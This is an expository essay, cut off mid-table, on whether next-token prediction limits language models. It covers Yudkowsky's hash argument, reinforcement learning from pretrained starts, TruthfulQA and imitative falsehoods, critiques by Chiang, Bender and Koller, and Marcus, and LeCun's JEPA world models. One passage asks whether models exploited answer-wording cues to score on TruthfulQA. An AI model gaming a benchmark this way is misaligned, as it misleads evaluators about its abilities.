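One of his examples is text that lists a hash before the input that produced it. A hash function turns any input, such as a password, into a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing the string takes a tiny fraction of a second, but the only known way to reverse a good hash function is to try one input after another. The person who made the list chose the passwords, ran the function and put each hash before its password. A model that processes text from left to right has to predict the password from the hash, which is vastly harder than anything the writer did.

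The loss rewards a model for putting probability on the exact token that follows, and gives no credit for a plausible alternative. Some tokens take more ability to predict than they took to write. A model only as able as the writers therefore has a higher loss than a more able one would, and training still pushes it to improve. Yudkowsky contrasts this with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real ones. Such a system could pick a password, compute its hash, and print the hash before the password, as on the web page. Its output would look right even though it never had to reverse the hash.

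Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though the gap is smaller. When a scientist reports an experiment, the model has to predict the result that the scientist only had to record. The model gets one pass through its layers to predict each token of a paragraph that an author may have polished for hours. Mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because predicting one requires knowing the writer well enough to tell which mistake is coming. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play someone's errors without being equally prone to them. He therefore rejects the word "simulator" along with "imitator", and he would be surprised if a system built to predict text thought the way people do.

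He also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Critics in the comments objected that a task has no definite difficulty until someone says how well it must be done. Predicting everything one will see would also take superhuman intelligence, but people get by with predicting some of it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the same comparison to defend language models, arguing that people are also predictors of what they will sense next, and that nobody takes this to be the whole truth about them. The comparison helps both sides, because it shows that a predictor can be intelligent and that an endlessly hard task can leave a system at an ordinary level of ability.

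A narrower claim still holds, which is that human ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly. The loss itself therefore does not limit a model to the writers' level. But we can infer little from this about how strongly training pushes a model past that level, because a model can have a low average loss and still fail on rare and important tokens.

Sutskever's detective novel example shows how weak the training incentive to reason can be. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and six suspects. A model that can't identify the culprit gives each suspect a probability of one sixth, which produces a loss of 2.6 bits on the name. At 1.4 bits per token, the total loss on the book is about 140,000 bits, so solving the mystery would lower it by about 0.002%. Failing to solve every mystery in the corpus would barely raise the model's average loss.

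The hash example is also weak because no model is likely to learn the skill, even though the incentive to learn it is real. Yudkowsky concedes something similar about another of his examples, text that gives the product of two primes before the primes, where he says GPT obviously won't predict the factors if the primes are large. The incentive matters most for skills that a network can learn and that help in many places. Keeping track of who knows what, for instance, helps predict court opinions and emails as well as detective novels. A defender can correctly add that once a model has mastered the easy tokens, any further improvement has to come from the hard ones, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will improve further.

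### Imitation as a starting point

There is also a more modest case for pretraining, in which imitation only has to give reinforcement learning somewhere to begin. Its first premise is that a system which learns from results can surpass its teachers. The second is that such learning needs some successes to build on. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a successful attempt earns a reward $R=1$ and a failed one earns 0. After $n$ attempts $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the change in the weights $\theta$ is proportional to

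$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i)$ is the direction that makes attempt $y_i$ more probable. If every attempt fails, every term is zero and the system learns nothing.

The third premise is that a pretrained model succeeds some of the time. If only one sequence of 20 tokens solves a task, a network that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 would find it about once in $10^{108}$ attempts. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 would find it about once in 87. Real tasks usually have many solutions, but that reduces the difference only slightly.

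Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI years before ChatGPT. He told Patel that in a project called Universe, agents tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They began by hitting keys more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for them to learn anything. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the language model had to come first. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* (2023) describes similar evidence from games. An agent watched recordings of people playing the dungeon game NetHack before it began reinforcement learning, and the players didn't have to be very good. Across five test environments, agents pretrained in this general way did better than agents without pretraining.

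In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel argued to Sutton that imitation gives a model a prior, a reasonable first idea of how to approach a problem, and so a chance of getting some answers right. He mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also argued that people learn by imitation, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to reason out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton rejected the idea of such a prior because, in his view, next-token prediction has no goal that could make one answer right and another wrong.

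Sutton's preferred model is an animal that learns from experience. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replied that evolution gives animals most of their ability before they start learning. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, like an untrained reinforcement learning system. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, and Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution".

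Patel later challenged this comparison. He argued that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning more than it supplies knowledge. Karpathy agreed that there was a difference, but answered that pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning, since a network that learns to continue patterns also learns to pick up new ones from the text it is given.

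The usual counterexample is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had first trained on human games. Karpathy thinks Go is too simple and closed to tell us much about the real world. A first success is also easy to get in Go, because one side always wins when a beginner plays against itself, so even random play earns rewards, whereas a random attempt at writing an accounting program earns none.

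In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that learning from human games hadn't kept AlphaGo below human level. AlphaZero, which learned without them, was better, but AlphaGo was also superhuman. He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but took civilisation from water wheels to solar panels.

Patel also described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted the token. This is only half right, because a model that had to sample the right token before getting a reward would need about a million tries, on average, if it assigned that token a one-in-a-million probability. The pretraining loss uses the right token every time, whatever the model predicted. That is why pretraining can begin from random weights, and Patel's case for pretraining is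 stronger if the two kinds of learning are different.

The main weakness of this case is that a starting point can also limit what the search finds. A method with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base model may never come up, and so may never earn a reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a related trade-off in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*. Training before reinforcement learning should narrow the model's options to a compact set of useful actions, which speeds up the search but risks discarding the best one. Sutton complains that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it. Karpathy, who shares some of this worry, suspects that memorised knowledge holds models back on tasks that differ from what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of that knowledge while keeping the ability to solve problems.

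Experiments suggest that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve but does not fully determine it. *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay* summarises work at Carnegie Mellon University with artificial reasoning tasks. The researchers counted a problem as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning extended that reach only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. In practice, models have also picked up working habits that their rewards did not specify. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says that models trained on checkable tasks learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they found an answer.

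### A laboratory's case in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended combining pretraining with reinforcement learning in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026). He said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, plentiful and varied data, long training and an objective that can keep scaling. He counts both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as such objectives. According to Amodei, results from reinforcement learning on many kinds of task now improve in proportion to the logarithm of training time, as they do in pretraining. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the training time by the same factor.

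Patel raised Sutton's objection that a system with a real ability to learn wouldn't need specially built exercises to master Excel or a web browser. Amodei acknowledged that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person sees, but he guessed that this probably doesn't matter. Unlike a brain, a model starts from random weights, so he places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

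Amodei said the reinforcement learning exercises are meant to produce general ability, as training on broad text once did. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the web, and when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern with a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to other work. He put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He was least sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

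This forecast relies mostly on the comparison with GPT-2, which is imperfect. People had already written about nearly everything when OpenAI collected text for GPT-2. But reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored, and somebody still has to work out how to score a Mars mission or a novel.

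## The view that imitating text gives an unreliable synthesis

Amodei's forecast assumes that imitation gives later training a sound base. Many critics doubt this, saying that a model trained on human writing ends up with a fluent but unreliable blend of it. Their arguments differ widely in what they would prove. Some would show only that base models make mistakes, which few people deny. Others would also count against finished assistants, or even rule out intelligence in any system built this way.

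### Contradictory sources

A web corpus contains both vaccine research and anti-vaccine forums, and training rewards a model for imitating both. Because the writers disagree about the world, critics see no reason to expect training to produce a single picture of it. A 2023 column in Communications of the ACM adds that a GPT model has nothing built in to tell truth from falsehood, so it can't check its own answer.

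The blend also favours the people who write most online. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and that a 2016 survey found 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. OpenAI then filtered GPT-3's web data by selecting pages that resembled GPT-2's training text.

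*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of the argument, separates two kinds of error. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812, but the product is 152,643. It hadn't learned to multiply, and a model that fitted the same text better should do better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, which is what many people write. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text, and a better imitator should produce more of these.

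"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests language models on 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 answered 20% truthfully by the paper's count (Andreas gives 38%). A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% of a sample of 250 truthfully. The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. GPT-3's score, for example, fell from 37% at 350 million weights to 20% at 175 billion.

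Part of this fall occurred because the small models were often vague. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so even "no comment" passed. The smallest GPT-3's answer about the mirror was that if you smash it, you can't see anything. The largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 18% of the time, compared with 14% for the smallest. But vagueness can't explain the whole fall, because the larger models also did worse at choosing among answers that Lin and colleagues had written.

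The choice of questions might also have distorted the result. More than half of the 817 questions had passed a filter that removed any the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used in the filtering, showed the same decline. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. So imitation probably caused a substantial share of the false answers.

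The same results weaken a piece of evidence for the simulator view. Attributing the answers to Professor Smith raised the share of GPT-3's answers that were truthful to 58%, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Most of the increase in truthfulness came from noncommittal answers.

Newer models soon began to improve with size again, but so slowly that a straight-line extrapolation gave OpenAI's InstructGPT a score of only 48% at $10^{20}$ weights, nearly 600 million times as many as GPT-3 had. Lin and colleagues rightly warned against relying on a line through three points. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators published *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which introduced a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. They judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. They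 also report that even base models now seem to improve with size, although these still do substantially worse than assistants of similar general ability.

These later scores need some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version from the wording of the answers alone. The two-answer version was meant to fix this, but a later audit, *judging by the cover*, found that features such as an answer's length, or whether it opens with a negation, still help to separate true answers from false ones. TruthfulQA's creators doubt that models exploited such cues, because nearly all of the models scored higher with two options than with five or six. This is weak evidence, since guessing also scores higher with two options.

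Still, the prediction that better imitation would bring more falsehood failed. A plausible reason is that tide tables, log files and research papers tend to agree because they describe the same world, whereas people are wrong in many different ways. A network can also keep contradictory opinions separate by tracking who holds them, as Andreas's network did.

This reply addresses the worry about incoherence better than the worry about truth. Andreas's network could tell A writers from B writers, but nothing in its training indicated which were right. Post-training can supply that information by rewarding an assistant for answering as the careful writers do. So the argument holds for a base model with an ordinary prompt, but it applies to an assistant only where the trainers failed to correct a misconception or shared it. It gives no reason to think that language models can't become intelligent,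 since people also grow up among contradictory opinions.

### A blurry copy of the web

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attributed the errors to lost information. His essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", which The New Yorker published in February 2023, opens with a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013 the staff noticed that a copy of a house plan gave three rooms the same area, although the original gave each a different one. To save memory, the machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and its software had treated the three area labels as one. The copy was sharp, so the error was hard to notice.

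Chiang compares ChatGPT to a lossy compression of the web, which keeps the gist and loses the exact words. When a detail is missing, the model fills the gap with something plausible, as an image program fills in missing pixels from their neighbours. Because the sentence is grammatical, the reader can't tell which details were filled in. He adds that the loss makes the model seem cleverer than it is, since we assume that a student who rewords a textbook instead of reciting it has understood it.

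The premise is hard to dispute, since a model's weights can't hold its whole corpus. But Sutskever's case for language models also rests on compression, because a network can save space by finding the rules behind the text. Chiang also wrote that the best way to compress a file full of sums is to learn arithmetic, but he took GPT-3's mistakes with larger numbers as a sign that it hadn't done so. Both agree that the model compresses its corpus but disagree about what it retains, which only experiments can settle.

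Chiang also suggested a way to judge a model: see whether its maker is willing to train the next one on its output. Saving a JPEG again and again makes it worse each time, and he expected OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's text out of GPT-4's training data. By that measure, models have come a long way, since developers now train on trillions of synthetic tokens. (It isn't a clean pass. The "Good luck!" endings in K2-Horizon's exercises look very much like the marks left by saving a picture twice.)

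If Chiang is right, a model that answers from memory will get details wrong, especially those that few texts mention, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. An assistant that looks up the birthday avoids this problem. Whether the remaining errors are permanent is a separate dispute. Chiang doesn't suggest another way to build the system.

### Work that leaves no trace in the text

Even a perfect copy of the web would lack whatever nobody wrote down. *Process vs. Product* gives the example of a textbook writer who realises that one concept depends on another planned for a later chapter. The writer goes back to the outline, moves the later concept forward, does some research and changes an earlier example. The published book shows none of this. Similarly, a model can be trained on every Sherlock Holmes story without any record of how Conan Doyle devised the plots.

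The Communications of the ACM column goes further, arguing that some knowledge can't be recorded. It argues that reading a description of a physical skill doesn't give someone the skill, so language models can learn only a small part of what people know. The column compares this to a result in computer science, that there are infinitely more functions than programs to compute them. The comparison proves little, because nobody has shown that people compute functions that no program can. The point about skill is better, though it applies more to physical skills, such as playing the violin, than to writing tasks, such as drafting a legal brief.

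For work done at a computer, the missing process can often be recorded. *Process vs. Product* describes a Google tool trained on the sequence of edits that programmers made. Starting from an empty file, the tool first wrote a minimal working program, then added features one at a time, revising earlier parts as it went. But the recordings held only edits, so the tool had nothing to learn from when a programmer stopped typing to think for five minutes.

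The essay named three developments that could prove its pessimism wrong. Models might learn to reason step by step, which they have since done. Researchers might find a way for models to learn from small amounts of data, as people do. Or models might have seen so many finished works that they could produce a new textbook in one go by a deep kind of pattern matching. The author expected step-by-step reasoning to need special training for each type of task. It did need special training, and Patel and Amodei were arguing about how much of that training carries over from one task to another.

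If sound, the argument would show that a base model is poorly prepared for long projects. It is much weaker against an assistant that has also trained on the process. The essay proposes different training, not a new architecture.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however much of it there is. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the controversy, the claim had already set off a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

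They call the visible or audible side of language its form: marks on a page, sounds, bytes. A speaker uses form for some purpose that concerns something outside language, for instance to get a listener to open a window. They call this purpose the communicative intent. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents, meaning is a relation

$$M\subseteq E\times I,$$

a collection of pairs $(e,i)$ in which people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. A corpus contains only the $e$ of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't hold enough information for a model to learn the relation.

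They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable on the seabed. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to be friendly and consistent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope and can't build anything, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. A is satisfied only because she reads a meaning into the words. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, and the octopus can't give a useful reply.

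Bender and Koller's second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program running. It should fail when asked to run one, because the code alone doesn't show what the computer does with it. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, short pieces of code that specify the output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller accept that these tests provide some grounding, a link between form and something outside it, but say that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them.

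This concession seems larger than they admit. A corpus contains many such pairs, since people post programs with their output and recipes with complaints about the results. When a model predicts a program's output, the loss measures how good the prediction was, without anyone having to label it a test.

Bender and Koller also answer the objection that a large enough corpus would suffice. They argue that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep saying new things. That follows only if the octopus can't generalise, and a language model has far too little capacity to rely on memorising. The octopus also has less to learn from, since it has only overheard two people chatting, while a language model is trained on thousands of books that discuss ropes, levers and bears.

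The octopus story contains two claims. The first, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of real objects, is plausible. The second, that its messages would eventually expose it as an impostor, has fared badly as a prediction about language models. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with a bear, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and in one case no number at all. They argued that no pure language model could do even this sum. GPT-3, published by OpenAI the same year and also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error.

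A defender of the argument can say that such a model has learned only a reflection of meaning in the text, which Bender and Koller allow is possible. But if that reflection is good enough for sums and for advice about bears, we can no longer use the argument to predict what a model will fail to do, and the remaining dispute is mostly about the word "meaning".

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't apply to most current assistants, because Bender and Koller exempt systems that train on text paired with photographs, on dialogues marked for success, or on answers labelled as correct. They also expect that language models may become important parts of a system that does understand. They ask researchers to provide grounding and design more careful tests, but they don't specify an architecture.

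A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues explained why people would see understanding where there is none. In conversation, we work out what the other person believes and wants, and we do the same with the author of a letter or a book. We can't easily stop when the text comes from a machine, so we read an intention into it that was never there. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

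Fluent mistranslations can cause harm. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was wrong but fluent, so a reader who couldn't check the Arabic had no reason to doubt it.

The parrot argument is sound as a warning about evidence, because a fluent answer is little evidence of how a model arrived at it, and test scores can mislead too. Google's model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers balanced out the verbal cues in the questions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also say that a language model's text can't rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. This doesn't follow, since Andreas's network learned to represent its writers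 from text alone. The way to find out what a network represents is to look inside it.

Their paper is mainly about harm. They ask researchers to choose and document their data carefully instead of collecting as much of the web as they can, and to study how models get their scores. This would change the field's priorities but would not replace the architecture of its models.

### A cultural technology

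In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe large models as the latest cultural technology, a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. Knowledge has always had to pass between people in some external form, such as speech, writing or diagrams, and cultural technologies such as printing change how it passes. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, and they think the debate about whether models are becoming intelligent agents starts from a mistake.

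The comparison explains how something can be very useful and hold more knowledge than any one person without being a mind. A library does this without forming plans, and a market price does it in a different way, by summing up what thousands of buyers and sellers know. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in May 2026 with *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a "category error" to think of large models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

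This argument depends less on models' errors than the others do. Libraries hold many mistaken books, and people have learned to use them with care. If the argument is sound, more of the same training won't turn a model into an agent, whether or not the model gets its facts right.

janus would agree that the network isn't an agent but would add that it can produce characters that are, which no library does. The comparison with bureaucracies also cuts both ways. A bureaucracy is a social technology, yet it pursues aims and often resists being abolished. (Its aims come from the people inside it, a defender could say, but a language model has learned from people with aims too.) Nor does anything about print or markets show what happens when developers take such a technology and reward it for getting results. The same object could be a cultural technology when it summarises a report and an agent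 when it spends a week running a vending machine. Farrell and colleagues want social scientists and computer scientists to study the effects of these models together, and they have no rival design to offer.

### Statistics without explicit models

Gary Marcus's complaint predates all of these essays. In 2018 he told the New York Times that the systems of the day were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose", which Bender and Koller quote with approval. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, he granted that each new model was more likely than the last to get a given answer right. He attributed this to more data about how people string words together, and saw no sign that the systems had gained the cognitive models of the world he thinks they lack.

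He starts from the premise that reliable thinking needs an explicit record of things and their properties, which the system can consult and update. For example, a database with an entry listing Canberra as Australia's capital returns Canberra every time, even if the question has a misplaced apostrophe. A base model has no such entry, only probabilities that shift with the wording of the question. Training on more text improves the probabilities without creating the entry, so on this view errors become rarer but remain a danger.

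A defender of language models can reply that a network might hold a usable model of the world in its weights without anything as orderly as a database. Researchers would have to study trained networks to find out whether language models do this, because the training objective doesn't settle it. Marcus can fairly respond that people need to know when they can rely on an answer, and that they can't learn this from a rise in average accuracy.

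If Marcus is right, his conclusion applies much more broadly than Chiang's or Bender and Koller's. It covers assistants as well as base models, because post-training adjusts the same weights and adds no explicit records. It would not cover a language model that writes and runs a program, or one that looks up Canberra in a database, because part of such a system is symbolic. Marcus wants more systems like these, and he is the only one of these critics to propose a different architecture, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols.

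## The view that intelligence needs a learned model of the physical world

Yann LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models lack a proper model of the world, but he wants a neural network to learn that model from video and other sensor data, without explicit symbols. He won the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025, after 12 years at the company. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), has raised $1.03 billion to build such models.

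According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would result. In symbols,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action and the hat marks a prediction. This is narrower than the everyday sense of knowing about the world, and some products that companies sell as world models meet it only in part.

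LeCun's argument has two premises. One is that a system can't act intelligently unless it can predict what its actions will do. The other is that language models can't do this and won't learn to do it from text, because much of what people know has nothing to do with language. Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun, quotes him as saying that language models are useful but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. (Gamble discloses that AMI is in the portfolio of Zetta, an investment firm.)

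He makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks manipulating symbols is the reasoning itself. In other domains, he says, reasoning is a search through possible futures, and a language model has no world model to search them with. He considers step-by-step reasoning in text a very inefficient substitute for this search. Separately, he argues that a language model's errors multiply as its output gets longer.

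The first premise is persuasive for any machine that can break things. The second seems too strong as LeCun states it. A language model can usually tell you what happens to a glass that rolls off a table, and one that repairs code has to predict, at least roughly, what a command will do. He would reply that models have simply become familiar with the kinds of question people ask. His exception for symbol manipulation also covers much of the work people do on computers, so physical tasks are the clearest test of his view.

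### A child's eyes and a corpus of text

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibres, and he estimates that each fibre carries about one byte a second. Both eyes together therefore deliver

$$5.8\times10^{7}\ \text{s}\times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{fibres}\times 1\ \text{byte/s}\approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

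A training corpus of 30 trillion tokens, somewhat larger than K2-Horizon's, also comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, at three or four bytes per token. LeCun says a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot does from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

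The arithmetic is sound, and it offers an explanation for why models need so many more words than a person does, which puzzled Amodei. On LeCun's account, the child gets the rest of its data through its eyes. The same idea explains how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. After years of watching things move, the teenager already knows what happens when a car takes a bend too fast and doesn't have to learn it by crashing.

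It's unclear whether the number of raw bytes measures how much a learner can learn from them. An eye pointed at a wall sends nearly the same signal every second, whereas text contains what a writer thought was worth recording. A reader can learn from one sentence that a mushroom is poisonous, but couldn't learn it just by looking at the mushroom. LeCun himself holds that a good learner should discard most visual detail because it is unpredictable, which also counts against treating all bytes alike.

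A defender of this view can answer that repetition helps a learner. Seeing hundreds of objects fall, from different angles and in different light, is a good way for a child to learn that unsupported objects fall. That may well be true, but it would mean that the variety of what the child sees matters more than the number of bytes.

The standard counterexample to LeCun's calculation is people who are blind from birth, who receive none of his $10^{14}$ bytes of visual data and grow up as intelligent as anyone else. Blind children still learn about the physical world through touch, movement and hearing, so intelligence may still need contact with the world. But a child can evidently lose nearly all of the data that LeCun counted and still learn what matters. The calculation is therefore better evidence that text isn't the only rich source of data than that text is inadequate.

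### Why not predict the pixels?

LeCun told Gamble that he tried for about ten years to get models to learn from video in the obvious way, by predicting the next frame as language models predict the next word, and essentially failed. He explained why with the example of a pen balanced upright and then let go. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction, let alone what every pixel will look like.

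Suppose the pen is equally likely to fall left or right, and a network has to output a single next frame. If its loss is the squared error of each pixel, the best output is the average of the two outcomes, a picture of two half-transparent pens. A language model avoids this problem because it can give a separate probability to each of its 250,000 or so tokens, whereas nobody can list every possible frame.

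LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the missing input rather than the input in full detail.

Take his example of a car approaching a fork in the road. Call the part of the video that the network sees $x$ and the part it has to predict $y$. An encoder turns $x$ into a list of numbers, $s_x$, known as its representation or embedding, and a second encoder turns $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor then estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$. The prediction error is

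$$E(x,y,z)=D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x,z)\big),$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance. The extra input $z$, the latent variable, stands for whatever $x$ leaves open, in this case whether the car turns left or right. For each video, the system uses the value of $z$ that makes the error smallest.

The representation can keep the car's position and speed while omitting the trees beside the road. Training encourages this because unpredictable details only add to the error. The drawback is that a JEPA can't easily generate a picture of what it predicts.

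### Collapse, and how to prevent it

This freedom creates a problem that next-token prediction doesn't have. The corpus fixes the right answer for a language model, but a JEPA computes its own target. It can therefore also lower its loss by making the target trivial, a failure researchers call collapse. For example, if both encoders output a row of zeros for every video, and the predictor does the same, the error is always zero but the network has learned nothing.

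The latent variable can cause a different kind of collapse. If $z$ contains as many numbers as $s_y$, the predictor can ignore the video and copy the answer from $z$. LeCun therefore wants $z$ to carry as little information as possible. For example, if $z$ can take only two values, the predictor can make only two predictions about each video.

Preventing the encoders from collapsing is harder. One option is to also train on mismatched pairs, such as the start of one video with the end of another, and to raise the model's prediction error on them. LeCun argues against this because the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers to add a term to the loss that keeps the representations informative.

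Variance-invariance-covariance regularisation, or VICReg, does this with two penalties, which *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes from lectures that LeCun gave in 2022, explains. During training, the program looks at the representations of a whole batch of examples. For each component $v_i$ of the representation, it adds

$$\max\!\big(0,\ 1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v_i)}\big)$$

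to the loss. A collapsed encoder has no variance, so every component incurs the full penalty of 1. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by writing the same varying number in every position, so the other term penalises correlations between components.

Many of the larger JEPAs use a moving-average target instead. The encoder that produces the target is a delayed copy of the main encoder. If the main encoder's weights are $\theta$, each training step updates the copy's weights, $\bar\theta$, by

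$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta,$$

with $m$ slightly below 1. Training adjusts the main encoder and the predictor to match the target, but it never adjusts the target directly to make it easier to match. This works well in practice, although nobody fully understands why. A row of zeros would still give a perfect score, so the method depends on training never getting there.

LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, replaces the delayed copy with a statistical test. It pushes the representations of a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud of points that forms the same bell curve when projected onto any line. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the method projects the points onto many random lines and measures how far each projection is from that bell curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem implies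 that a cloud has the right shape if its projections match the bell curve on every possible line. A collapsed encoder fails the test on every line because it puts all its points in one place.

### Planning by search

A JEPA for robots also gives the predictor the robot's action, which turns it into a world model in LeCun's sense. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal. It then looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is nearest the goal:

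$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}}\ \lVert \hat s_H-s_{\text{goal}}\rVert,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead.

The usual search procedure, the cross-entropy method, begins with random sequences of actions. The world model predicts where each one leads, and the program keeps the best few, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, then takes a new picture and plans again, so it can correct a bad prediction before the error grows.

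For longer tasks, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs. A lower level makes detailed predictions over short periods, and a higher level makes less detailed ones over longer periods. Similarly, a person planning a trip to Paris thinks about getting to the airport before thinking about which leg to move.

The 2022 design also includes a module that measures the system's "discomfort", which the system acts to minimise. Engineers would hard-wire one part of this module, as evolution gave animals hunger and pain. A second part would learn to predict future discomfort. The system would therefore get its goals from its designers and its knowledge mainly from observation.

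### Robots that plan with V-JEPA 2

The most substantial test of these ideas on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper by LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta. They trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The network learned to predict the representations of hidden patches of each video. A second encoder, whose weights were a moving average of the first's, produced the target representations.

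They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each recording included the arm's movements but no label for the task or whether it succeeded. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

For comparison, Assran and colleagues tested Octo, a 2024 controller that learns by imitating recorded movements. Octo had already trained on more than a million recordings of robots, and they then fine-tuned it on the full dataset from which their 62 hours came. Each system had ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The table gives the average success rates.

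| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
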